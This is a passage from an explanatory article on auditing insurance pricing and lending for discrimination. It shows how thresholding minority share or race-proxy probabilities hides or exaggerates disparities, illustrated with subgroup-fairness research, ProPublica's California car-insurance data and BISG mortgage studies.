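The tolerance matters more. Suppose an insurer adds a surcharge only in the middle tenth of areas, ranked by minority share. At a cutoff just below these areas, the upper group contains 55% of all areas, and 10 out of every 55 pay the surcharge, so the gap between the two groups' averages is 10/55 of the surcharge. At a cutoff just above them, the gap is the same size with the opposite sign, and at every other cutoff it is smaller. With a tolerance of $25, the insurer could charge these areas an extra $137.50 and pass at every possible cutoff. If it surcharged the top tenth instead, the gap at the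 cutoff just below those areas would equal the full surcharge, so any surcharge over $25 would fail.

Comparing all areas above a cutoff with all areas below it therefore detects differences well at the ends of the scale but poorly in the middle. An auditor who compared the middle tenth with all other areas would see the full $137.50 difference.

### Combinations of attributes

Computer scientists call a closely related problem fairness gerrymandering. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagined a population divided equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts every Black man and white woman and rejects every Black woman and white man. It satisfies parity on race and on gender because it accepts half of each racial group and half of each gender.

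The U-shaped surcharge in the table (60, 0, 0 and 60 dollars) has the same structure as the race-and-gender example. One yes-or-no variable can record whether an area is above the 50% line, and another whether it is in the upper half of its side of that line. The average surcharge is 30 dollars for both values of each variable, so an auditor sees the difference only by combining them. The race-and-gender example needs two attributes, but a single continuous attribute can produce the same problem.

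Kearns and colleagues proposed to require parity across a very large family of groups. For a given tolerance γ, each group g in the family must satisfy:

(fraction of the population in g) × |overall acceptance rate − acceptance rate in g| ≤ γ

The first factor gives small groups less protection. If γ is 0.005, the acceptance rate can be off by 5 percentage points in a group that is a tenth of the population, and by 50 points in one that is a hundredth. Some allowance like this is unavoidable because nobody can reliably estimate the rate in a tiny group. For the group above a cutoff, the left-hand side equals F(1 − F) times the size of the gap.

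A fairness test must also limit which groups it covers. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong, so a test that covered every possible group would rule out every imperfect classifier. Kearns and colleagues therefore considered only groups that can be defined by a simple formula on the protected attributes.

Their audit turns the search for a mistreated group into a prediction problem. If a formula that uses only protected attributes can predict the classifier's decisions better than a constant guess, the people it picks out have an unusual acceptance rate. The researchers proved that this search is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for simple formulas, but they expected ordinary learning methods to do well on real data.

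They tried it on the Communities and Crime data because its protected attributes are real numbers. They chose 18, including the shares of several racial groups, each group's income per head and the racial make-up of the police. Each group consisted of all communities whose weighted sum of the 18 attributes exceeded some value. This is still a cutoff, but the search covers every possible cutoff and every choice of weights.

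The classifier predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, and the audit compared false positive rates, or how often it wrongly labelled a lower-crime community as high-crime. In each round, the algorithm searched for the group with the largest violation and adjusted the classifier to reduce it. The resulting classifiers ranged from one with an error rate of about 12% and a violation of 0.025 to one with an error rate of about 21% and no violation that the search could find. The violation is weighted by group size, which for false positive rates is the number of lower-crime communities in the group as a fraction of all communities. If that fraction is a tenth, a violation of 0.025 means that the group's false positive rate is 25 percentage points away from the overall rate.

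The search might have missed worse groups, so the same researchers checked it in a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). Using only two protected attributes, the white share and the Black share, they tested each weighting on a grid of 400. The largest violation fell from 0.028 before the algorithm began correcting the classifier to less than 0.0028 after 1,301 rounds.

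The follow-up also compared classifiers trained for subgroup fairness with those from an older algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, which enforces parity on each attribute separately. Because the older algorithm accepts only categorical attributes, the researchers split every continuous attribute at its mean. They then used the original values to search for groups that its classifiers treated unfairly. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers did much worse than those trained for subgroup fairness. In the fourth, which concerned law students, the two methods performed about equally well.

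This is evidence that parity on indicators can leave large disparities in real data. But it does not isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the older algorithm both thresholded the attributes and ignored their combinations. All the measurements also come from the training data.

### Searching many groups without false alarms

An auditor who looks inside groups will always find some differences and has to separate real ones from chance. Cherian and Candès (2023) developed a method for this in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. The method repeatedly resamples the audit data, records the largest error across all groups in each sample (adjusted for group size), and uses these errors to set a margin of error that holds for every group at once.

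One demonstration tested a model whose prediction ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. It used a continuous variable running from 0 to 5 and checked the model on every interval with endpoints at multiples of 0.1, for a total of 1,275 overlapping intervals. Data from 4,000 simulated cases showed, with 95% confidence, that the prediction ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. An auditor could use the same method to put an upper bound on how far average prices depart from the overall average in any band of minority share, including bands in the middle.

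A less demanding approach flags individual groups and limits the expected proportion of flags that are false. Cherian and Candès did this with a 10% limit for 58 combinations of race, gender and age in data on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes another method with the same aim. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a simulation that cuts a continuous variable into 26 intervals and tests each against a tolerance of 0.25. With 1,000 cases, an interval contains about 38, and in one version of the test the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of each interval's average is then about 0.16, so an interval whose true average only slightly exceeds the tolerance would be hard to detect.

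Computation is a separate obstacle only when there are many attributes. With one attribute and n areas, a computer can try every way to split the data, since there are at most n − 1. For groups defined by weighted sums of many attributes, *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an algorithm that works if the attributes follow a normal distribution and each group contains half the population. The amount of data it needs grows steeply with the precision required. Huang and Juba (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that no efficient algorithm can reach high precision even in this favourable case, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe.

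Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, assume that every protected attribute has already been reduced to a yes or a no. Ten such attributes make 1,024 subgroups, many of them nearly empty, so the method enforces parity only on subgroups with enough data, and on each attribute separately. It compares whole distributions, which is stricter than comparing averages. But if one of the attributes is a minority share cut at 50%, the method cannot detect a difference in treatment between areas at 55% and 95% unless another attribute separates them.

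### Differences that follow permitted factors

An insurer could reasonably object that a price difference within a group is not discrimination if it reflects accident risk. Areas that are 95% minority may have more accidents than areas that are 55% minority. Raw prices within a group can therefore mislead in the same way as Berkeley's overall admission rates, which were not broken down by department.

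But an auditor who accepts risk as an explanation has to apply it inside the groups as well as between them. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 dollars in every area below the 50% line, exactly as risk predicts. Above the line, there are two bands of equal size:

| Minority share | Premium that risk predicts (dollars) | Premium charged (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50–75% | 1,060 | 1,000 |
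| 75–100% | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Average above 50% | 1,030 | 1,030 |

The areas with the most minority residents pay 60 dollars more than their risk predicts, and the areas in the band below them pay 60 dollars less. A comparison of group averages doesn't show these differences. The upper group pays 30 dollars more on average and has 30 dollars more predicted risk, so risk appears to explain the whole gap.

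Among areas with a predicted premium of 1,000 dollars, those above the line pay 60 dollars more, so comparing areas of equal risk reveals the problem here. But this comparison can miss the problem if it uses only the indicator. If every area had the same risk and the surcharge alternated between bands, the two groups would match at that risk level, as they do in the original example. Testing the insurer's defence therefore requires checking whether price varies with the minority share itself among areas of equal risk. If it does not, the defence holds within the groups too.

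Such a test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 areas, four bands of minority share and five levels of risk, there are 20 cells with an average of 50 areas each. If prices within a cell have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the standard error of the difference in average price between two cells of that size is 20 dollars, and a true difference of 30 dollars would usually not be statistically significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors report a subgroup with too little data as unresolved instead of fair, along with the smallest difference the test could have detected. Auditors who still suspect harm can examine other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works, which factors it uses and the organisation's documented practices.

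## What happened when the cutoff was varied in California car insurance data?

Ritov and colleagues tested nine car insurers in California for discrimination twice, first using each ZIP code's minority share and then using a yes-or-no label based on that share. The result changed only for Progressive. They then repeated the test on Progressive's quotes at nine cutoffs from 10% to 90%. Its prices differed between the two groups by more than risk and chance could explain at four cutoffs, but not at the other five.

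The quotes and the risk measure both came from a 2017 investigation by ProPublica and Consumer Reports, so any weakness in that data also affects the test.

### The quotes and the measure of risk

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains how the reporters obtained 30 million quotes for 44 driver profiles from a commercial data provider. The main analysis used only the liability insurance prices for one profile, a teacher with a Toyota Camry. Liability insurance covers injuries and damage that a driver causes to others.

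To measure risk, the reporters asked regulators in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for insurance claims by ZIP code. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them. The reporters used these claims to calculate each ZIP code's average loss, the payout per insured car, which Ritov and colleagues later used as their measure of risk. The average loss combines claims from nearly all insurers in a state (about 70% of the market in Texas), so it may differ from the losses of the company being examined. California's claims dated from 2007 to 2011, several years before the quotes.

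### Where ProPublica drew the line

The reporters defined a minority ZIP code differently from state to state. In Texas the minority share had to exceed 66%, but in Illinois and Missouri they lowered the cutoff to 50% to get a large enough sample. A ZIP code that is 60% minority therefore counts as a minority area in Illinois but not in Texas. Even at the 50% cutoff, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a reanalysis of the Illinois quotes, counts only 104 minority ZIP codes out of 923. ProPublica describes checks with other driver profiles and statistical models, but none with another cutoff.

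For California, the reporters used a label that already existed. The California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Report on Underserved Communities* calls a ZIP code "underserved" if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The proportion of uninsured motorists is ten percentage points above the state average.
- Income per head is below the state median.
- At least two-thirds of residents belong to minorities.

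The department found 145 such ZIP codes. It uses the label to monitor whether people can get insurance, not whether they pay a fair price. A ZIP code that is 95% minority but has an above-median income does not qualify, so it is placed in the comparison group with the whitest areas in the state. The main news story, ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, describes the Californian definition as a non-white population above 66% and leaves out the criteria for income and uninsured drivers.

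### What the reporters found

For each company, the reporters fitted one curve of price against average loss in minority ZIP codes and another in the remaining ZIP codes. They averaged the prices each curve predicted and divided the minority average by the average for the remaining ZIP codes. A ratio of 1.10 means the company charged 10% more in minority ZIP codes than in others of similar risk. They calculated these ratios only for ZIP codes with an average loss above $250 ($200 in Illinois), where the two groups had similar losses.

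| State | Definition of a minority ZIP code | Companies with a ratio above 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Minority share above 50% | 33 of 34 |
| Missouri | Minority share above 50% | 21 of 25 |
| Texas | Minority share above 66% | 9 of 18 |
| California | "Underserved" label | 8 of 21 |

The two states with the lower cutoff had the most companies above 1.10. This does not show that the cutoff mattered, because the states also regulate insurers differently. California's rules are among the strictest in the country, and Illinois's are among the loosest. Without results at a common cutoff, nobody can say how much of the difference between states comes from the cutoff.

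The news story gives an example from Chicago. Insurers had paid out about 172 dollars per car each year in a mostly minority part of the city, against 216 dollars in a wealthier and largely white area. But Geico Casualty quoted the same driver 409 dollars in the first area and 338 dollars in the second.

In California, Missouri and Texas, the disparities appeared only in the riskiest ZIP codes. Julia Angwin, one of the reporters, said in the Buffalo Toronto Public Media interview *Are Car Insurers Making Minorities Pay Higher Premiums?* that prices in minority areas rose with risk, as one would expect, but levelled off or fell in whiter areas. She called this an "unexplained discount" for the riskiest white neighbourhoods.

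### The criticisms and the reply

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, objected in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* that the reporters had compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers in a ZIP code. In his example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost an insurer 200 dollars, and those who drive 5,000 cost 100 dollars. Everyone in one ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a mostly minority ZIP code drives 5,000. An insurer that would charge a 10,000-mile driver 200 dollars in either place is pricing correctly, but that premium equals the average loss in the first ZIP code and is double the average loss in the second.

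ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied in the trade magazine Carrier Management that they had compared minority ZIP codes with whiter ones that had similar accident costs. They would therefore not have matched Lynch's two ZIP codes, whose average losses are $200 and $100.

However, the objection holds if mileage differs between the two ZIP codes. Suppose both have an average loss of 100 dollars, but people drive 10,000 miles in the white one and 5,000 in the minority one. Each mile in the minority area then costs the insurer twice as much, so a 10,000-mile driver should pay twice as much there. ProPublica's method would count the whole difference as a disparity. The reporters got similar results with their other driver profiles, but they list these as differing in age, gender, and the number of drivers and cars, not in mileage. Lynch gave no figures showing that mileage varies this way.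 Ritov and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has the same weakness, and that ideally they would have used claims from drivers who match the profile.

The California Department of Insurance objected that one insurer's losses in a ZIP code may differ considerably from the industry average. Angwin called this fair. The reporters could check it for only one company, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a 2015 filing. When they used those losses instead of the industry average, the disparity at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied rose from 14% to 21%, which supports their conclusion about Allied. But the correlation between Nationwide's losses and the state's industry averages was only 0.43, so the industry average is a rough estimate of what a particular insurer pays out.

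The department later acted on part of the study by requiring Nationwide and USAA to adjust their rates, according to *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*, Consumer Watchdog's reprint of ProPublica's September 2017 follow-up story. California lets insurers group neighbouring ZIP codes where they have little data, and regulators said that both companies had applied this rule incorrectly. Some groupings gave risky rural ZIP codes, which tend to be relatively white, a lower risk than the state's own figures did. The department also developed a new way to review rates, based on ProPublica's method.

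A department spokeswoman nevertheless said that the ProPublica analysis had revealed no "valid legal issues", and Nationwide denied that its new rates were connected to the study. In its letter *California Department of Insurance Review of Class Plan Filings for Disparate Pricing* (2017), Consumers Union, the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, asked the department to review past rates as well, which the department had decided not to do.

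The review showed that errors in how companies calculated risk caused at least some of the differences, but it did not show that anyone had used race to set prices. The grouping rule may also explain why prices might not rise smoothly with the minority share. The rule depends on how much data an insurer has and which ZIP codes are next to each other, so its effect could be large at some minority shares and absent at others.

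### How the kernel test works

Ritov and colleagues tested whether price depends on the minority share among ZIP codes of equal risk. They used a four-step method from *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Peters and colleagues, 2012) that compares every ZIP code with every other. An auditor could instead sort ZIP codes into bands of similar risk and compare them within each band, but that would add more cutoffs.

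1. **Score the similarity of each pair.** A kernel is a formula that converts the distance between two values into a similarity score. The usual choice is k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2σ²), which gives 1 for identical values and almost 0 for distant ones. The width σ determines how quickly the score falls. With a width of 20 percentage points, minority shares of 49% and 51% score 0.995, while 55% and 95% score 0.14. For n ZIP codes, the scores fill a table with n rows and n columns. The analyst makes one table for minority share (K_A), one for risk (K_Z) and one for price and risk together (K_YZ), then centres each table so that its rows and columns average zero.

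2. **Remove what risk predicts.** The analyst uses the risk table to predict the patterns in the other two tables and keeps only what is left over. In matrix notation, R = ε(K_Z + εI)⁻¹, and the leftover tables are R K_YZ R and R K_A R. Here I is the identity matrix, and the small number ε limits how closely the predictions follow the data.

3. **Compare the leftovers.** The test statistic is T = (1/n) × trace(R K_YZ R × R K_A R). This is the same as multiplying the two leftover tables entry by entry, adding up the results and dividing by n. T is large if ZIP codes with similar prices, after allowing for risk, also tend to have similar minority shares, after allowing for risk.

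4. **Work out how large T could be by chance.** If price does not depend on minority share at equal risk, then in large samples T behaves like a weighted sum of squared random numbers. A computer simulates many such sums. The p-value is the fraction of them that exceed the actual T, and a p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of dependence.

The test can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. It can also detect a relationship that changes direction between low-risk and high-risk areas, because the price table includes risk. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simulated example in which two variables have a positive relationship at some values of the control variable and a negative one at others. A simpler test that averages over those values cannot detect the relationship in that example.

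Thresholding the minority share leaves K_A with only two starting scores, one for pairs of ZIP codes on the same side of the cutoff and one for pairs on opposite sides. With a 50% cutoff, ZIP codes at 49% and 51% count as just as different as ZIP codes at 0% and 100%.

The method has a reputation for finding dependence where none exists. These false alarms come from prediction errors in the second step, according to He and colleagues. If the analyst removes the effect of risk imperfectly, some of it remains in both leftover tables and looks like a link between price and minority share. In two of their simulations with no true dependence, the test reported dependence 21% and 10% of the time, well above the usual target of 5%. More data does not help unless the predictions also improve. Zhang and colleagues warn that a large ε or a wide risk kernel makes false alarms more likely, while small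 values can hide real dependence. Ritov and colleagues do not state which settings they used.

An inaccurate measure of risk could have the same effect. The analyst can adjust only for the risk that average loss captures. If average loss misses some of the real risk, and the missing part is related to minority share, an insurer that prices purely by risk could still fail the test.

### The results for nine insurers

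The table gives the p-values Ritov and colleagues found for each version of the test. The last column gives the ratios ProPublica calculated using the underserved label, shown as a range where the companies in a group had different ratios.

| Insurer | p-value with minority share | p-value with underserved label | Price ratio in risky ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.98 |
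| Berkshire Hathaway (Geico) | 0.488 | 0.456 | 1.03 |
| Farmers | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.07 |
| Liberty Mutual | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.12–1.33 |
| Mercury | 0.925 | 0.648 | 1.02 |
| Nationwide | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.10–1.14 |
| Progressive | < 0.001 | 0.365 | 1.05–1.07 |
| State Farm | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.06 |
| USAA | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.18–1.19 |

Six of the nine insurers failed both versions and two passed both, so thresholding changed the result for one. These nine cases do not establish how often it would change results elsewhere.

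A p-value does not measure harm. Allstate's p-values are below 0.001, yet it charged about 2% less in risky underserved ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes of similar risk. The kernel test detects any dependence of price on minority share, including lower prices for minority areas. Unlike the test, the ratios also leave out ZIP codes with low average losses, where Allstate's prices may follow a different pattern.

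Progressive charged 5% to 7% more in risky underserved areas, depending on the company within the group. These differences are below ProPublica's 10% mark and close to those for Farmers and State Farm. Yet Farmers and State Farm failed the test that used the label, while Progressive passed. Progressive's prices may vary more for other reasons, which would make a difference of the same size harder to detect.

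Ritov and colleagues also tested 15 insurance groups in Illinois outside Chicago and eight in Texas, using the minority share itself. Every p-value was below 0.001, even for Progressive in Texas, where ProPublica put the price difference in risky areas at only 1.4%. These uniform results could mean that every insurer charges for something other than risk that is related to minority share, or that average loss is too crude to remove the effect of risk. The two clear passes in California show at least that the test does not fail every company. *B-Fair* (2026), a spatial reanalysis that does not use a yes-or-no label, gives the Illinois results some support, as it also finds higher prices in minority areas at the same risk.

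### The sweep for Progressive

To find out why Progressive's two results disagreed, Ritov and colleagues dropped the conditions on income and uninsured drivers. They defined a group by minority share alone, using nine different cutoffs, and repeated the test for each one.

| Cutoff | p-value | Verdict at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.297 | Pass |
| 20% | 0.778 | Pass |
| 30% | 0.698 | Pass |
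| 40% | 0.002 | Fail |
| 50% | < 0.001 | Fail |
| 60% | 0.010 | Fail |
| 70% | 0.110 | Pass |
| 80% | 0.061 | Pass |
| 90% | 0.009 | Fail |

All nine tests used the same prices and the same measure of risk, so the verdicts differ only because the researchers moved the cutoff. An auditor would have reported strong evidence against Progressive with a cutoff of 50% but none with a cutoff of 30%. The regulator's threshold of two-thirds lies between a cutoff at which Progressive fails the test and one at which it passes.

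Judging each p-value only by whether it is below 0.05 exaggerates some of the differences between cutoffs. The p-values at 80% and 90% are on opposite sides of 0.05, but in an ordinary test of averages they would correspond to z values of about 1.9 and 2.6, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The contrast between 30% and 50% is much larger. Ritov and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests.

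### What the passes could mean

Thresholding can hide discrimination within groups, but it may not explain every test that Progressive passed. A high p-value can also mean that the test had too little information to detect a real gap.

The group below a low cutoff may contain few ZIP codes, and so may the group above a high cutoff. Ritov and colleagues do not report the group sizes. But small groups cannot fully explain why Progressive passes at 70% and 80%, because it fails at 90%, where the group above the cutoff can be no larger.

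Dilution could explain why Progressive passed at low cutoffs. If its risk-adjusted prices were higher mainly in ZIP codes with minority shares above 40% or 50%, a cutoff of 20% would group those ZIP codes with many cheaper ones. The pass and renewed failure at higher cutoffs could reflect prices that rise and fall as minority share increases, or just random variation. The p-values alone can't separate these explanations, because they don't show the direction or size of the gap at any cutoff. A graph of Progressive's risk-adjusted prices against minority share would help.

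The underserved label raises a further problem because it is not simply a cutoff on minority share. Ritov and colleagues note that only 33% of the ZIP codes with a minority share above 60% are underserved. (They offer this to explain a difference from the test on minority share itself, but the explanation makes sense only for the test on the label.) All 145 underserved ZIP codes have a minority share of at least two-thirds, so about 440 ZIP codes (145 / 0.33) must be above 60%. The label leaves roughly 295 of these in the comparison group.

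Suppose Progressive added the same surcharge in all 440 ZIP codes above 60% and nowhere else. With a 60% cutoff, the gap between the two groups would equal the full surcharge. With the label, 295 of the 1,503 ZIP codes in the comparison group would also have the surcharge, so the gap would shrink to about 80% of it. The standard error would grow by about 56%, because the labelled group has only 145 ZIP codes. In an ordinary comparison of averages, these two changes would cut z roughly in half and raise a p-value of 0.010 to nearly 0.2.

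Progressive could therefore pass a test that uses the label even if it treated every ZIP code above 60% alike. The disparity concealed by the label would then be among the ZIP codes that are not underserved, where 295 would pay the surcharge and about 1,200 would not. Income could also matter. If Progressive charged more in wealthier minority areas than in poorer ones, the label would put the minority areas with the highest premiums in the comparison group.

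The p-values may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues derived their test for independent cases, but Californian insurers can price neighbouring ZIP codes as a group. If ten ZIP codes share one estimate of risk, their quotes provide less information than ten separate decisions would. This could make the failures look more certain than they are, including the one found with the minority share itself (p < 0.001).

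## What changes when the number is a probability that a person belongs to a group?

A ZIP code's minority share is the attribute being tested, so a 50% cutoff puts every ZIP code in the correct group. More exact shares would do nothing about disparity within those groups. A proxy probability only estimates whether a person is Black, so a cutoff will put some people in the wrong group, and better probabilities would reduce these mistakes.

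Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US lenders are not allowed to collect race from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, and that health plans lack this information for most members. Mortgages are an exception, so researchers use mortgage data to check methods for estimating race.

### How BISG works

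The usual substitute for a record of race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census tables of how common each surname is in each racial group with census tables of the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used BISG in a car-loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a version for LinkedIn members.

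For each racial group, the auditor multiplies two numbers and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

Suppose there are only two groups, and a certain surname belongs to 6 in every 1,000 Black people and 2 in every 1,000 white people. (These figures are invented.) In a census tract where 20% of residents are Black, the products are 0.006 × 0.2 = 0.0012 for Black and 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016 for white. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is therefore 0.0012/0.0028, or 43%. The same surname gives very different results in other tracts:

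| Black share of the tract | Probability that the person is Black | Label with an 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | White |
| 20% | 43% | None |
| 70% | 88% | Black |

The calculation assumes that the census tables are accurate for the people under study, and that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. Neither assumption is exactly true. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census surname files also leave out rare names, which removes many minority surnames (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024, *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*). Studies have generally found BISG probabilities to be accurate for the population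 as a whole, but larger errors arise when an auditor uses them to estimate a gap between groups.

### Labels or weights

One option is to assign people to a group when their probability of belonging to it reaches a cutoff such as 80%, discard anyone left unassigned, and compare the groups' average outcomes. Statisticians call the result the thresholded estimator.

The other option, the weighted estimator, counts each person partly in every group. An applicant with a 43% probability of being Black adds 0.43 of an application to the Black total and 0.57 to the white total. If pᵢ is person i's probability of belonging to a group and Yᵢ is 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal, the group's estimated approval rate is:

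Σ pᵢYᵢ / Σ pᵢ

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analysed both. It begins with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The high-income one contains 70 members of an advantaged racial group and 30 of a disadvantaged group, and the low-income one has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live, so a 50% cutoff labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone else as disadvantaged.

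The first two lending policies in the table come from Chen and colleagues. The third is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped. The weighted estimates come from the formula above. All gaps are in percentage points, with the advantaged group ahead.

| Approval rates (advantaged / disadvantaged group) | True gap | Gap with a 50% cutoff | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income area 100% / 100%, low-income area 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
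| High-income area 70% / 80%, low-income area 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| High-income area 80% / 70%, low-income area 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Under the first policy, the lender approves applicants by neighbourhood alone. The cutoff counts 30 approved disadvantaged applicants as advantaged and 30 rejected advantaged applicants as disadvantaged, which raises the measured gap from 40 points to 100. Under the second policy, the lender favours disadvantaged applicants over their advantaged neighbours, and the cutoff still more than quadruples the gap.

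### The two sources of error

Chen and colleagues derived a general formula for the error in a group's estimated approval rate when there are two groups and plenty of data. It simplifies to:

error = w × Δ₁ − s × Δ₂

The first term comes from people the cutoff wrongly includes. w is the fraction of people with the group's label who do not belong to the group, and Δ₁ is their approval rate minus that of correctly labeled members. The second term comes from members the cutoff leaves out by giving them the wrong label or none. s is the fraction of the group left out, and Δ₂ is their approval rate minus that of correctly labeled members.

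For the advantaged group under the second policy, w and s are both 0.3. The approval rate is 70% for its members in the high-income neighbourhood, 80% for their disadvantaged neighbours and 20% for its members in the low-income neighbourhood. So Δ₁ is 0.1, Δ₂ is −0.5 and the error is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The estimated approval rate is 73% instead of 55%.

The cutoff is certain to overstate the true gap if all four of these conditions hold and at least one of the differences is not zero:

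- Among people labelled advantaged, those who are really disadvantaged do at least as well as the true members.
- Among people labelled disadvantaged, those who are really advantaged do no better than the true members.
- Advantaged people whom the cutoff leaves out do no better than those it labels correctly.
- Disadvantaged people whom the cutoff leaves out do at least as well as those it labels correctly.

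If all four comparisons are reversed, the cutoff understates the gap. If only some are reversed, whether it understates or overstates the gap depends on the sizes of the terms. A high cutoff usually makes the second term dominate, because s is larger than w whenever fewer people receive a group's label than belong to the group.

### The mortgage experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. The public files contain no names, so they used the racial make-up of each census tract's adult population as the proxy instead of full BISG. One tract in Autauga County, Alabama, was 86% white, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander, and they assigned those four probabilities to every applicant from that tract.

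The researchers tried cutoffs of 50%, 80% and 90%. With all three, the estimated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants were too low and the rate for white applicants was about right, so the cutoffs exaggerated both groups' gaps with white applicants. As the cutoff rose, the exaggeration grew and the share of applicants with no label increased from 6.5% to 63%.

Only the last of the four conditions clearly held. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. The first two conditions failed because white applicants did better than their neighbours, which on its own would have made the cutoff understate the gap. The 50% cutoff came closest to the truth because these two patterns caused errors in opposite directions that partly offset each other, but Chen and colleagues warn that this might not happen with other data.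 For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who are less segregated from white people, the thresholded estimate could be too high or too low.

These results help explain a dispute over BISG. Earlier studies found that BISG exaggerated disparities, and critics of the regulator's car loan cases cited those studies. In this experiment, the exaggeration came from the cutoff, because the weighted estimator used the same probabilities and understated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants.

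The experiment also shows that the same number can describe a place or be used to guess a person's race. The Alabama tract is 86% white, and an auditor who compares tracts can use that figure without misclassifying anything. An auditor who uses it to guess that a single applicant is white will be wrong about one time in seven. Moving the cutoff then changes which people are mislabelled and discarded, which partly explains any change in the gap, so the change alone is not evidence of within-group disparity.

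### Who gets a label

BISG uses the neighbourhood as evidence, so people in segregated areas are the easiest to classify. With the invented surname, a person reaches the 80% cutoff for "Black" only if their tract is more than 57% Black. A Black person with the same surname in a tract that is 5% Black is labelled "white". Compared with all Black applicants, the people the auditor counts as "Black" therefore come disproportionately from mostly Black neighbourhoods, where incomes and approval rates are often lower.

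Some states ask voters for their race, so researchers can check for this effect in voter records. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) compared a commercial voter file with the self-reported race of 6.4 million voters in North Carolina. An 80% cutoff left 32.1% of them without a label. Although the labels it assigned were correct 92.8% of the time, the racial mix of the labelled voters was far from that of the whole electorate.

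Giving everyone the label of their most likely group keeps the whole sample but can undercount some groups. If 100 people each have a 30% probability of being Black, about 30 of them are Black, yet this rule labels none of them Black. In North Carolina, it counted 28.2% fewer Black voters than had reported being Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. Dong and colleagues attribute 16.3 percentage points of this to inaccurate probabilities and 11.9 to the conversion into labels. They proved that the conversion can cause an undercount even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 30% of the people with a 30% probability of being Black are Black.

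Both labelling rules made mostly white counties look even whiter. An audit that uses either rule is therefore likely to miss Black residents of white areas, who may face the most discrimination. Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly where possible. For tasks that require labels, they propose choosing all the labels together so that each group's total matches the sum of its probabilities. In North Carolina, this halved the error in the estimated racial mix and reduced accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%.

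### Why weighting also fails

Weighting by probability keeps every applicant but mixes the groups. If a lender turns down a Black applicant whose estimated probability of being Black is 40%, 60% of that refusal counts against the white approval rate. When Black applicants do worse than white applicants with similar names and addresses, this makes the gap between the two approval rates look smaller than it is.

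Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the error in a group's weighted approval rate is:

−E[Cov(membership of the group, approval | proxies)] / (group's share of the population)

The covariance is positive if members of the group do better than other people with the same proxies. Under the third policy in the earlier table, the covariance for the advantaged group is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 in each neighbourhood. That group makes up half the population, so its estimated approval rate is 0.021 / 0.5 = 0.042, or 4.2 points, too low. The other group's is 4.2 points too high, and the estimated gap is about 22 points instead of 30. The weighted estimator is most misleading when a lender treats neighbours of different races differently, which is the kind of discrimination that ZIP code comparisons also miss.

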